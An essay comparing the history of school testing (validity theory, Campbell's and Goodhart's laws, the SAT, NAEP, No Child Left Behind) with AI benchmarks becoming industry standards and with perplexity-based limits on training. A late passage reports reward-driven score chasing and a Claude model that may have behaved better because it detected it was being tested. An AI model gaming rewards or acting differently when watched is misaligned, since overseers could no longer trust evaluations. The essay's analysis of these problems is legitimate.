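# What educational testing history teaches about a single AI benchmark becoming an industry standard

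## What a test score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and regulators treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Sometimes one benchmark becomes the number that everybody quotes. American schools have decades of experience with that situation. When a state attaches rewards and penalties to the results of one test, teachers prepare their pupils for it, and scores can rise faster than learning. Education researchers have measured this gap and tried remedies, and their record is much older than anything comparable in AI. Understanding their findings requires a few ideas from test theory, starting with sampling.

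Teachers give a twelve-year-old a maths paper to find out whether she can do mathematics, and her answers to its fifty questions matter mainly as evidence of that. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes the same point about AI: people want a system that can do mathematics because they may ask it to file their taxes or price their insurance, and a score on any one benchmark matters to them only as evidence of that ability.

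Each question or task in a test is an item, and one particular set of items is a form. The ability that the testers are after, such as mathematics or software engineering, is the construct. The construct shows itself across a domain, meaning the full range of tasks that call for it. A form holds a few dozen or a few hundred items, while the domain runs to many thousands of tasks, so a test works like an opinion poll. Suppose a pupil could solve a fraction $p$ of the domain, and the testers draw $n$ items at random. Her score will then miss $p$ by a typical amount (the standard error) of

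$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

For a pupil who can solve 70% of the domain, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 50 items and about 2 points with 500. A fairly short test can therefore give a decent estimate of how a pupil would do across a huge domain.

A test score is a sound estimate of a pupil's command of a domain only while the test items represent the tasks left off the test. Suppose the domain has 10,000 tasks, the pupil can do 7,000 of them, and she gets 35 of 50 items right. A tutor who has seen the test teaches her the 15 items she missed. Her score rises from 70% to 100%, but her command of the domain rises only from 70% to 70.15%. Nearly all of that gain is score inflation, the part of a score gain that isn't matched by a gain in the domain. Tutors have a reason to do this when the score carries stakes, meaning rewards or penalties.

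### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. People commonly call a test itself valid or invalid, but psychologists have long objected to this. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and they thought it in one sense naive even to ask whether a test is valid.

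The same test scores can support one conclusion better than another. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, is an example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judges it generally valid as a measure of how well a model answers grade-school maths questions. GSM8K's makers also offered it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and the paper is more cautious when readers take the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

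Validity can also change while the items stay the same. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, pointed out that a score depends on the test takers and the setting as well as the items, and concluded that validation never really ends. A test form that supported a sound conclusion last year may not support it this year if test takers now prepare differently.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, separated what a score means from what people do with it. He argued that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use based on it, and that bad consequences can rule out a use even when the interpretation is sound. For example, a maths test that works well for choosing a pupil's next course may be a poor basis for judging her teacher, and anyone who proposes using it to judge teachers has to provide new evidence.

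Gathering such evidence is difficult because nobody can observe an ability directly. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an imaginary test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. A measure of academic ambition should correlate with social class and career aims, but X hardly does, which is evidence against the idea that X really measures ambition. Psychologists now call agreement with measures of the same thing convergent validity, and the lack of strong agreement with measures of other things discriminant validity. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that when two tests that should agree do not, the correlation alone cannot show whether one of the tests is faulty or the construct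 is poorly defined.

### Two failures that need no coaching

A test can mislead even if nobody has prepared for it. Messick described two ways this can happen. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, meaning what it is supposed to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct raises or lowers scores.

A reading test that uses only short stories leaves out instructions, arguments and reports, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a child reads those. Bean and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI benchmarks that use the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore gives almost no evidence of how well a model handles large, awkward numbers, which language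 models still mishandled when Bean and colleagues wrote.

Scores can depend on something outside the construct. Messick's school example is a subject test with heavy reading demands, on which pupils who know the subject but read poorly, or are still learning English, get scores that are too low. Scores can also be too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. For models, the answer format is a common source of error. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output, such as the data format JSON, and a model that has the right answer but gets the punctuation wrong can score zero.

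*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project. The average correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that accept only an answer identical to the key, and 0.74 on ten others. HELM had shown its models worked examples of the answer format, and the 2026 study had not. Only three models appear in both datasets, so the figures are rough, but a ranking that depends on whether the model saw a sample answer is a poor guide to ability.

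People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of broader mathematical competence. A company that plans to feed a model's output straight into other software could reasonably count correctly formatted JSON as part of what it wants to measure.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

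Attaching stakes to a test creates a further problem, which two much-quoted laws describe. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell proposed one of them in the 1970s, in an essay on evaluating social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". People often forget the separate harm he described next, that such use also makes the indicator more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it is "intended to monitor".

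One of Campbell's examples shows both harms. Some American cities judged their police by the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to a pile of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions made the statistic less accurate and distorted sentencing. Campbell applied the law to schools as well. He thought achievement tests could be useful indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once the scores became the goal of teaching.

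Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply, each choosing the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this that year in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

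In 1997, Marilyn Strathern reworded Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

Neither Campbell nor Goodhart claimed much evidence for his law. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and in the first-person account *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Neither law predicts how much pressure will distort a score. Someone who accepts both and sees a school's average rise by ten points still can't tell whether the real improvement is nine points or one. They also can't tell whether the distortion will take one year or ten, or how it will happen, for example through narrowed lessons or cheating. The laws are reasons to check scores, but each test has to be checked separately. School researchers did eventually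 measure how much scores had been distorted.

### How AI benchmarks measure up

Knowing how good AI benchmarks are to begin with helps in judging what pressure does to them. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out those that clearly did not qualify, and 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522. The reviewers kept 445 papers, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark, and filled in the same questionnaire for each.

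| What the paper or benchmark does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Takes items from earlier benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Draws items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or runs statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the benchmarks that define what they measure, 47.8% define something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. Few benchmarks choose their items at random, which is a bigger problem for anyone who reads a score as an estimate of performance across a domain, because the standard-error formula assumes random draws. Targeted sampling, in which the makers map out the range of tasks and choose items to cover it, is also a respectable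 method, and more than half of the benchmarks use some. But 12.3% rely entirely on whatever dataset was convenient. And because so few papers report uncertainty, readers often cannot tell whether a lead of a point or two is real or due to luck.

The review's individual percentages could be somewhat off, because agreement was moderate on 46 papers that two people reviewed (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But the broad finding doesn't depend on any one figure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a plain-language account by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, reports that the vast majority of benchmarks fell short in at least one of five key areas.

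Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks from their papers, while Desai and colleagues used the logic of test X to study how benchmarks behave. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers say it measures, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They excluded four benchmarks with format problems and four on which the best model scored barely higher than the mid-ranked one. They then ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 and computed how well every pair of rankings agreed. If the labels mean anything, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other better than either does with a knowledge benchmark.

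Among capability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning and on knowledge agreed with each other about as well as rankings within either group. Only summarisation rankings stood apart. Results on individual questions point the same way. A model's right and wrong answers on a pair of benchmarks can be predicted from one ability for both or from a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

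By contrast, two safety benchmarks presented as measures of the same concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models in nearly unrelated orders, and sometimes in roughly reversed ones. The benchmarks used three answer formats: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

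The most telling case is BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy scores on BBQ track their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

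These results are less damning than they may look, because the limit that Cronbach and Meehl described applies in full. Safety concepts may have several independent parts, in which case good benchmarks would agree only weakly. Strong models may be better at everything, which would make all the capability rankings agree however well each benchmark measures what it is meant to. The method can find a distinction where one exists. It cleanly separates benchmarks of refusing harmful requests from benchmarks of over-refusal, which penalise turning down harmless ones, and models that score well on the first tend to score badly on the second. The study also covers only single-turn tasks, so its results don't apply to benchmarks in which a model works through many steps with tools. Still, a reader who sees "reasoning" on one benchmark and "knowledge" on another has little ground for treating the two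 scores as measures of different abilities.

### Pupils and models as test takers

Kearns attributes the clustering of capability scores to model size. Size predicts benchmark performance so strongly that the statistical methods psychologists use to extract abilities from human scores mostly extract size when applied to language models. Nothing about children plays the same role in their test scores. This is one of the reasons school findings need careful adapting before anyone applies them to AI.

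The most obvious difference between pupils and models is memory. A pupil who glimpses an item in advance remembers part of it for a while. A model can memorize items along with their answers if they appear in the internet text it trains on. Researchers call this presence of test material in the training data contamination, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. Models can also be sensitive to small changes in wording that rarely affect pupils. A child who has understood an arithmetic problem can usually solve it again with different names, but Kearns cites several studies in which new names or a paraphrase shifted models' scores drastically.

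A developer can also make many more attempts than a pupil, who sits a test form once, perhaps with a retake. The developer can run a public benchmark on every intermediate version of a model, with different prompts and settings, and publish the results it likes. Kearns gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of chat models where companies distorted the comparisons by reporting results selectively. Repeated attempts can also make scores misleading when no developer is dishonest. Bean and colleagues describe how a whole field gradually fits its methods to one set of items by keeping the techniques that raise a popular score and dropping the rest.

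Every copy of a released model is the same test taker, so one careful measurement covers all of them, which is not possible with students. But this also leaves few distinct test takers to study. A school study can draw on thousands of children who learned separately. The 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study came from only 31 families, and scores within a family were similar enough that the team had to treat families, not models, as the independent units when it calculated margins of error.

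The most important difference between school tests and AI benchmarks is who controls the learning. A school chooses its lessons, but children also learn from family, neighbours and reading, both before they start school and outside school hours. A developer chooses everything the model learns from and how long it trains. The developer is also judged by the score, and it usually makes those choices after the benchmark is public.

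## How one test becomes the standard, and who maintains it

Tests usually become standards because people need to compare things that are otherwise hard to compare. An admissions officer may have one applicant with straight As from a small rural school and another with mostly Bs from a demanding city school, and she can't tell from their grades which is the stronger student. If both have taken the same test, she can compare their scores. When she asks for scores, she also makes them more useful to other colleges, because more pupils take the test and the next college finds that most of its applicants already have a score. Economists call this a network effect. Eventually colleges and governments write the test into their rules, for example by setting a minimum score for a scholarship. After that, a rival test has to be good enough to justify rewriting the rules and losing the comparison with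 earlier years.

The SAT, the best-known American admissions test, took about four decades to go through these steps. The College Board, an association that colleges and schools formed in 1900, first gave it in 1926, to about 8,000 students. Harvard began using it in 1934 to choose scholarship students from schools it knew little about. In 1942 the Board dropped its older essay exams because of the war, and the SAT became the main test for its member colleges. The University of California began requiring it in 1968. Many colleges stopped requiring scores in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres, but several prominent ones have since required them again, starting with MIT in 2022.

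State tests became standards much faster, because a law made them so. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, states that took federal money for poor pupils had to test reading and maths every year in grades 3 to 8, and once in high school. Each state chose its own test and pass mark, and was supposed to get every pupil over that mark by 2014. A school that received the money and missed its target two years running had to let pupils transfer out. If it kept missing, it could be forced to pay for tutoring, replace staff or restructure. Districts could still give other tests, but only the state test carried these penalties.

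### From ImageNet to the launch table

AI benchmarks have mostly followed the SAT's route. Fei-Fei Li's research group published ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in 2009, and its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet missed the right label with all five of its guesses on about 15% of images, against 26% for the runner-up. The gap was hard to dismiss because everyone had used the same images, and vision researchers were soon reporting ImageNet results routinely.

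MMLU served the same purpose for language models. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020, with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to virology. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and that December Google made a score of 90.0% central to its Gemini announcement. Readers could compare the two companies' scores without knowing anything about either model.

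Bernard Koch and colleagues measured the resulting concentration in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records of which datasets machine learning papers used. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses, and research communities were concentrating on fewer datasets over time. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) found a similar pattern among language-model benchmarks in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They scored each benchmark's influence from its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then split the score among its authors' institutions. Of 424 institutions, the top three held nearly half the total influence, and the top one about 31%. By comparison, the most prolific model maker produced about 17% of the models in their data. The exact shares are uncertain because a language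 model guessed the authors' affiliations and the researchers did not merge variant names, but the imbalance is large enough that better data would probably still show it.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how such concentration arises. At each step a new evaluator arrives and, with a small probability $\gamma$, publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise she picks an existing benchmark $i$ with probability proportional to

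$$A_i^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the attention it has built up, $O_i$ grows with each use and fades with disuse, and $\beta$ is how much evaluators dislike overused tests. The exponent 1.5 means that a benchmark with twice the attention of another has almost three times the pull. With practically no new benchmarks, one test took over however strongly evaluators disliked overuse. With even a trickle of new ones, concentration collapsed. The threshold is hard to take literally, since it amounts to about one new benchmark in an entire run of 10,000 steps. The direction makes sense, though. Evaluators who are tired of a test can leave it only if they have somewhere to go.

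Developers do abandon standard benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Their developers now favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI series. The Indian models in the comparison do best on the two abandoned benchmarks, so a buyer cannot compare their strongest results with those of the leading models. One reason to drop a benchmark is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high and so close together that the benchmark cannot rank them. But the paper warns that a developer may also leave out a score to save money or to look better.

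By late 2026, developers typically launched a model with a table of scores on benchmarks they had chosen. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's table that November, with one of the two new models ahead on 13. Several lines had no score for Google's rival model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable scored 49.1% at its Xhigh effort setting, while Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium.

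Few buyers want to work through all that, and an index that combines many benchmarks gives them one number again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts the model at 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, first of 74 models, beside its price and speed. No single benchmark now dominates as MMLU once did, but demand for a single comparable number is as strong as ever. Whoever chooses the benchmarks in a popular index therefore has much of the influence that MMLU's creators had.

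### What rides on AI scores

The most direct use of benchmark results is in purchasing. A company choosing a model can look up costs and speeds on Artificial Analysis' page. At the top setting, Fable cost $26.54 and took about 44 minutes per index task. Cebrian and colleagues say investors, policymakers and journalists increasingly use benchmark scores as shorthand for a system's quality, and argue that a few very visible tests can contribute to boom and bust in expectations. They don't measure how much a score affects spending or investment, which would be hard to isolate because a new model's score, price and publicity all come out on the same day.

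Regulators also have an interest in which test becomes the standard. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity help determine whether it may go on the market. Someone has to choose the tests for those qualities, and if they choose a research dataset because it is convenient, doing well on it could become a condition of sale.

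Leading developers have also written capability thresholds into their safety policies. They commit to stronger safeguards before releasing a model that is capable enough in a dangerous area, such as helping to make biological weapons. This reverses the usual incentive to report high scores in a launch table, because a low score on a test of dangerous capability saves the developer trouble and delay.

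The AI safety laws in California and New York use a different number, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier of capability, were trained with less than that, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better algorithms had let the company train stronger models with less computation. The threshold is still in the laws, but it has become a poor guide to which models are powerful, and Anthropic has asked for one ten times lower.

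### Perplexity as a common limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should instead compare their models by how well they predict text. He published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$, then over $N$ tokens its loss is

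$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. Lower is better. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin. It also doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark does. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

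Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. In the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, he expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI could reach the first limit quite soon. According to 机器之心, its GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. Another drop of about the same size would bring OpenAI close to the top of Pachocki's range.

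Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in a wider proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

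Many safety researchers welcomed the publication. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. The same post notes the obvious problem that perplexity depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and on the test text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first reports a loss of 1.00 per token and the second 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The published figures are on such different scales that, on a naive reading, Anthropic crossed OpenAI's proposed danger zone before it had released anything. Its first Claude model, from March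 2023, has a loss of 0.313.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They worry more about gaming. In their deliberately silly example, a company trains an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Some cases would be hard even to define as gaming. For example, a company may have good technical reasons to switch to a training goal other than predicting the next token. The three authors still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party referees it.

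Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. 机器之心 reports his objections in detail.

The best documented limitation is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for solving problems. Kaplan compared loss with the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

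| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Pachocki had pointed out this weakness, but these figures show that it is large enough to put models in the wrong order.

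Kaplan also expected companies to make their losses look worse, and cited Goodhart's law. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and no customer pays for low pretraining loss, so a bad figure does the company almost no harm. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it. This is a prediction, since no company has yet faced such a limit, but the incentive is clear. School researchers worry most about incentives to make results look better, but a teacher whose bonus depends on pupils' progress between autumn and spring has a similar reason to welcome poor autumn results.

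His remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. He cited four Claude models that went through later training together and scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models with stronger pretraining did better. This evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledged. The best scorer, Fable 5.2, also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

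Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and tracking it alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. A mix of measures is harder to game than one number. But any inflation or saturation in the index's benchmarks also distorts the index, and its scores are already hard to compare because Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The two companies are the leading competitors in the contest they proposed to measure, so the most serious gap in either plan is the lack of an independent referee.

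In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, but this access may still come with conditions. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable motive, but the removals leave readers unable to check much of the reasoning.

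### Who maintains school tests

American schools have one test whose owner has little to gain from high scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, has tested samples of pupils since 1969, and researchers use it to check gains on state tests. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the federal Department of Education, runs it through contractors with money from Congress. The National Assessment Governing Board, a separate body that Congress created in 1988, chooses the subjects, decides what each test covers and sets the achievement levels. Its members include governors, teachers, testing experts and members of the public. Pupils don't receive individual scores, and the law forbids federal officials to use the results to reward or punish pupils, teachers or schools. Governors care how their states rank, but teachers have almost no reason to prepare their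 classes for NAEP.

None of this protects NAEP from the government that pays for it. In March 2025 the Department of Education announced it was cutting about half its workforce, and the statistics office went from roughly 100 employees to three. The following month the governing board dropped more than a dozen planned assessments but kept the maths and reading tests the law requires every two years. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the department proceed with the layoffs while the legal challenge continued. Contractors still do most of the daily work, and the office published twelfth-grade results that September. But government staff need to check the quality of the contractors' statistical work, and three people cannot check much of it.

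The College Board depends on customers instead. It is a non-profit membership organisation that gets most of its income from exams and related services. Students pay to take the SAT and colleges use the results, so the Board has a reason to keep colleges' trust. It also has reasons to keep the test short and popular, because students can take the rival ACT and states can choose either one as their high-school test. But the income does pay for upkeep, such as moving the whole American SAT to a shorter digital version in 2024.

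State tests have the most awkward arrangement, because the contractor's customer is also one of the parties being tested. The state education department typically hires a company such as Pearson or Cambium to write or run the test, and the officials who manage the contract look good when scores rise. Federal law partly remedies this by requiring states to submit technical evidence about their tests for review by outside experts. Those experts have a duty to look for faults, but the state still has an interest in rising scores.

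### Who maintains AI benchmarks

AI has no close equivalent of NAEP. Its benchmarks come from many kinds of organisation, most of which can stop maintaining them whenever they like.

| Maintainer | Main funding | Ties to the developers it tests | Who can insist on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| University authors | Research grants | Vary; many collaborate with developers or later join them | Nobody |
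| Developers | Their own revenue and investors | They test their own models | Nobody outside |
| Scale AI | Sales of data and services; Meta | Meta owns nearly half; developers have been customers | Nobody outside |
| Epoch AI, a non-profit | Grants and commissioned work | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Funders |
| Arena, a company | Investors; evaluation services | Developers are customers | Customers and investors |
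| ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit | Donations | Works with developers to test their models | Its board and donors |
| Artificial Analysis, a company | Subscriptions and services | AI companies are among its customers | Customers |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Members' fees | Members submit their own products | Members |
| Government institutes | Taxes | Largely depend on developers for early access | Ministers and legislators |

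University authors are often the most independent of these, but they have little reason to keep maintaining a benchmark, because repairing one rarely earns a publication the way creating one does. Four years after MMLU's release, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, a figure larger than some of the gains developers had been advertising.

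Many AI benchmarks need repair. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ones that developers commonly use in launch reports. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as wrong answer keys or instructions that omitted a grading requirement. Some of these findings will be wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests models on command-line work, 58% of the findings clearly matched faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, and some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The maintainers had proposed changes to 22 tasks, so some volunteers do maintain their benchmarks.

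AI developers have the money and skill to maintain benchmarks, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of a coding benchmark built by university researchers, and later stopped using it for internal evaluation because of faulty grading. The decision seems sound, and Wang and colleagues' agent independently flagged both tasks OpenAI had singled out. Still, it is uncomfortable for a company to declare that a benchmark used to rank its own models is no longer useful.

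Commercial ties can be harder to see than ownership. Scale AI helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while its main business was supplying training data to AI developers. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, began as Chatbot Arena, a project of Berkeley students and researchers. It became a company in 2025, raised $100 million that spring and now sells evaluation services to the developers it ranks. Those developers' selective submissions had already distorted the ranking. Even if paying customers don't get better ranks, the sales matter because the company has to decide how many private trials to allow and when to change the rules, and each decision affects its revenue.

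FrontierMath shows how such ties can damage trust even when nobody proves misconduct. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write exceptionally difficult problems for the benchmark, and OpenAI used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the work. Branford and Kraft say the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until o3's release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch kept some back for checking. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch can test for that with the ones it kept back, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But outsiders could not properly judge the o3 score when they first read it, and some of the mathematicians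 had not known who was paying.

Good benchmarks are expensive, so maintainers cannot simply refuse industry money. In Artificial Analysis' test of Fable 5.2, the model produced 275 million output tokens. At the list price of $40 per million, that is $11,000 for one model at one setting, not counting input. Designing the tests may be even harder than paying for them. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that there is a well-understood recipe for raising a score but not for creating a meaningful benchmark for the best models.

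MLCommons has a conflict of interest because its members include chip makers and AI companies that compete on its MLPerf tests of computing speed. It makes use of this rivalry by letting companies that submit results inspect each other's submissions before publication, since rivals have the expertise and the motive to catch cheating. This works less well when all the members share an interest, such as keeping a safety test easy.

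The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its puzzles private, runs official tests itself and has released new versions of ARC-AGI as models mastered the old ones. Donations keep it fairly independent of the companies it tests, but donors can stop giving, and no law would require anyone to take over.

Government institutes are the obvious candidates for a role like NAEP's. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have public money and technical staff, and neither sells models. But they have mainly tested particular models for particular risks, often before release and under agreements with the developers. Neither has NAEP's legal duty to give the same kind of test year after year and publish the results, and neither has a separate board to decide what the test should cover.

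## How schools raise scores without raising achievement equally

Whoever owns a test, teachers whose reputations or jobs depend on it will try to raise their pupils' scores. In 1951, when school tests still carried few consequences, the American testing expert E. F. Lindquist gave much the same warning as Campbell. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard education researcher, quotes Lindquist's warning in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) and complains that test designers have mostly ignored it. Koretz and his colleagues have sorted teachers' responses to a high-stakes test into seven types. Some raise achievement along with the score, some raise only the score, and several can do either.

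### Seven responses to a test

Supporters of high-stakes tests hope that teachers will respond by spending more time teaching, working harder or finding better methods. These responses usually produce real learning, at least up to a point, and there is some evidence that they occur. Under No Child Left Behind, untenured teachers of tested subjects reported longer hours in schools that risked missing their targets. Pupils in schools at moderate risk also did slightly better on a reading test that carried no penalties. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the national median to about the 53rd percentile.

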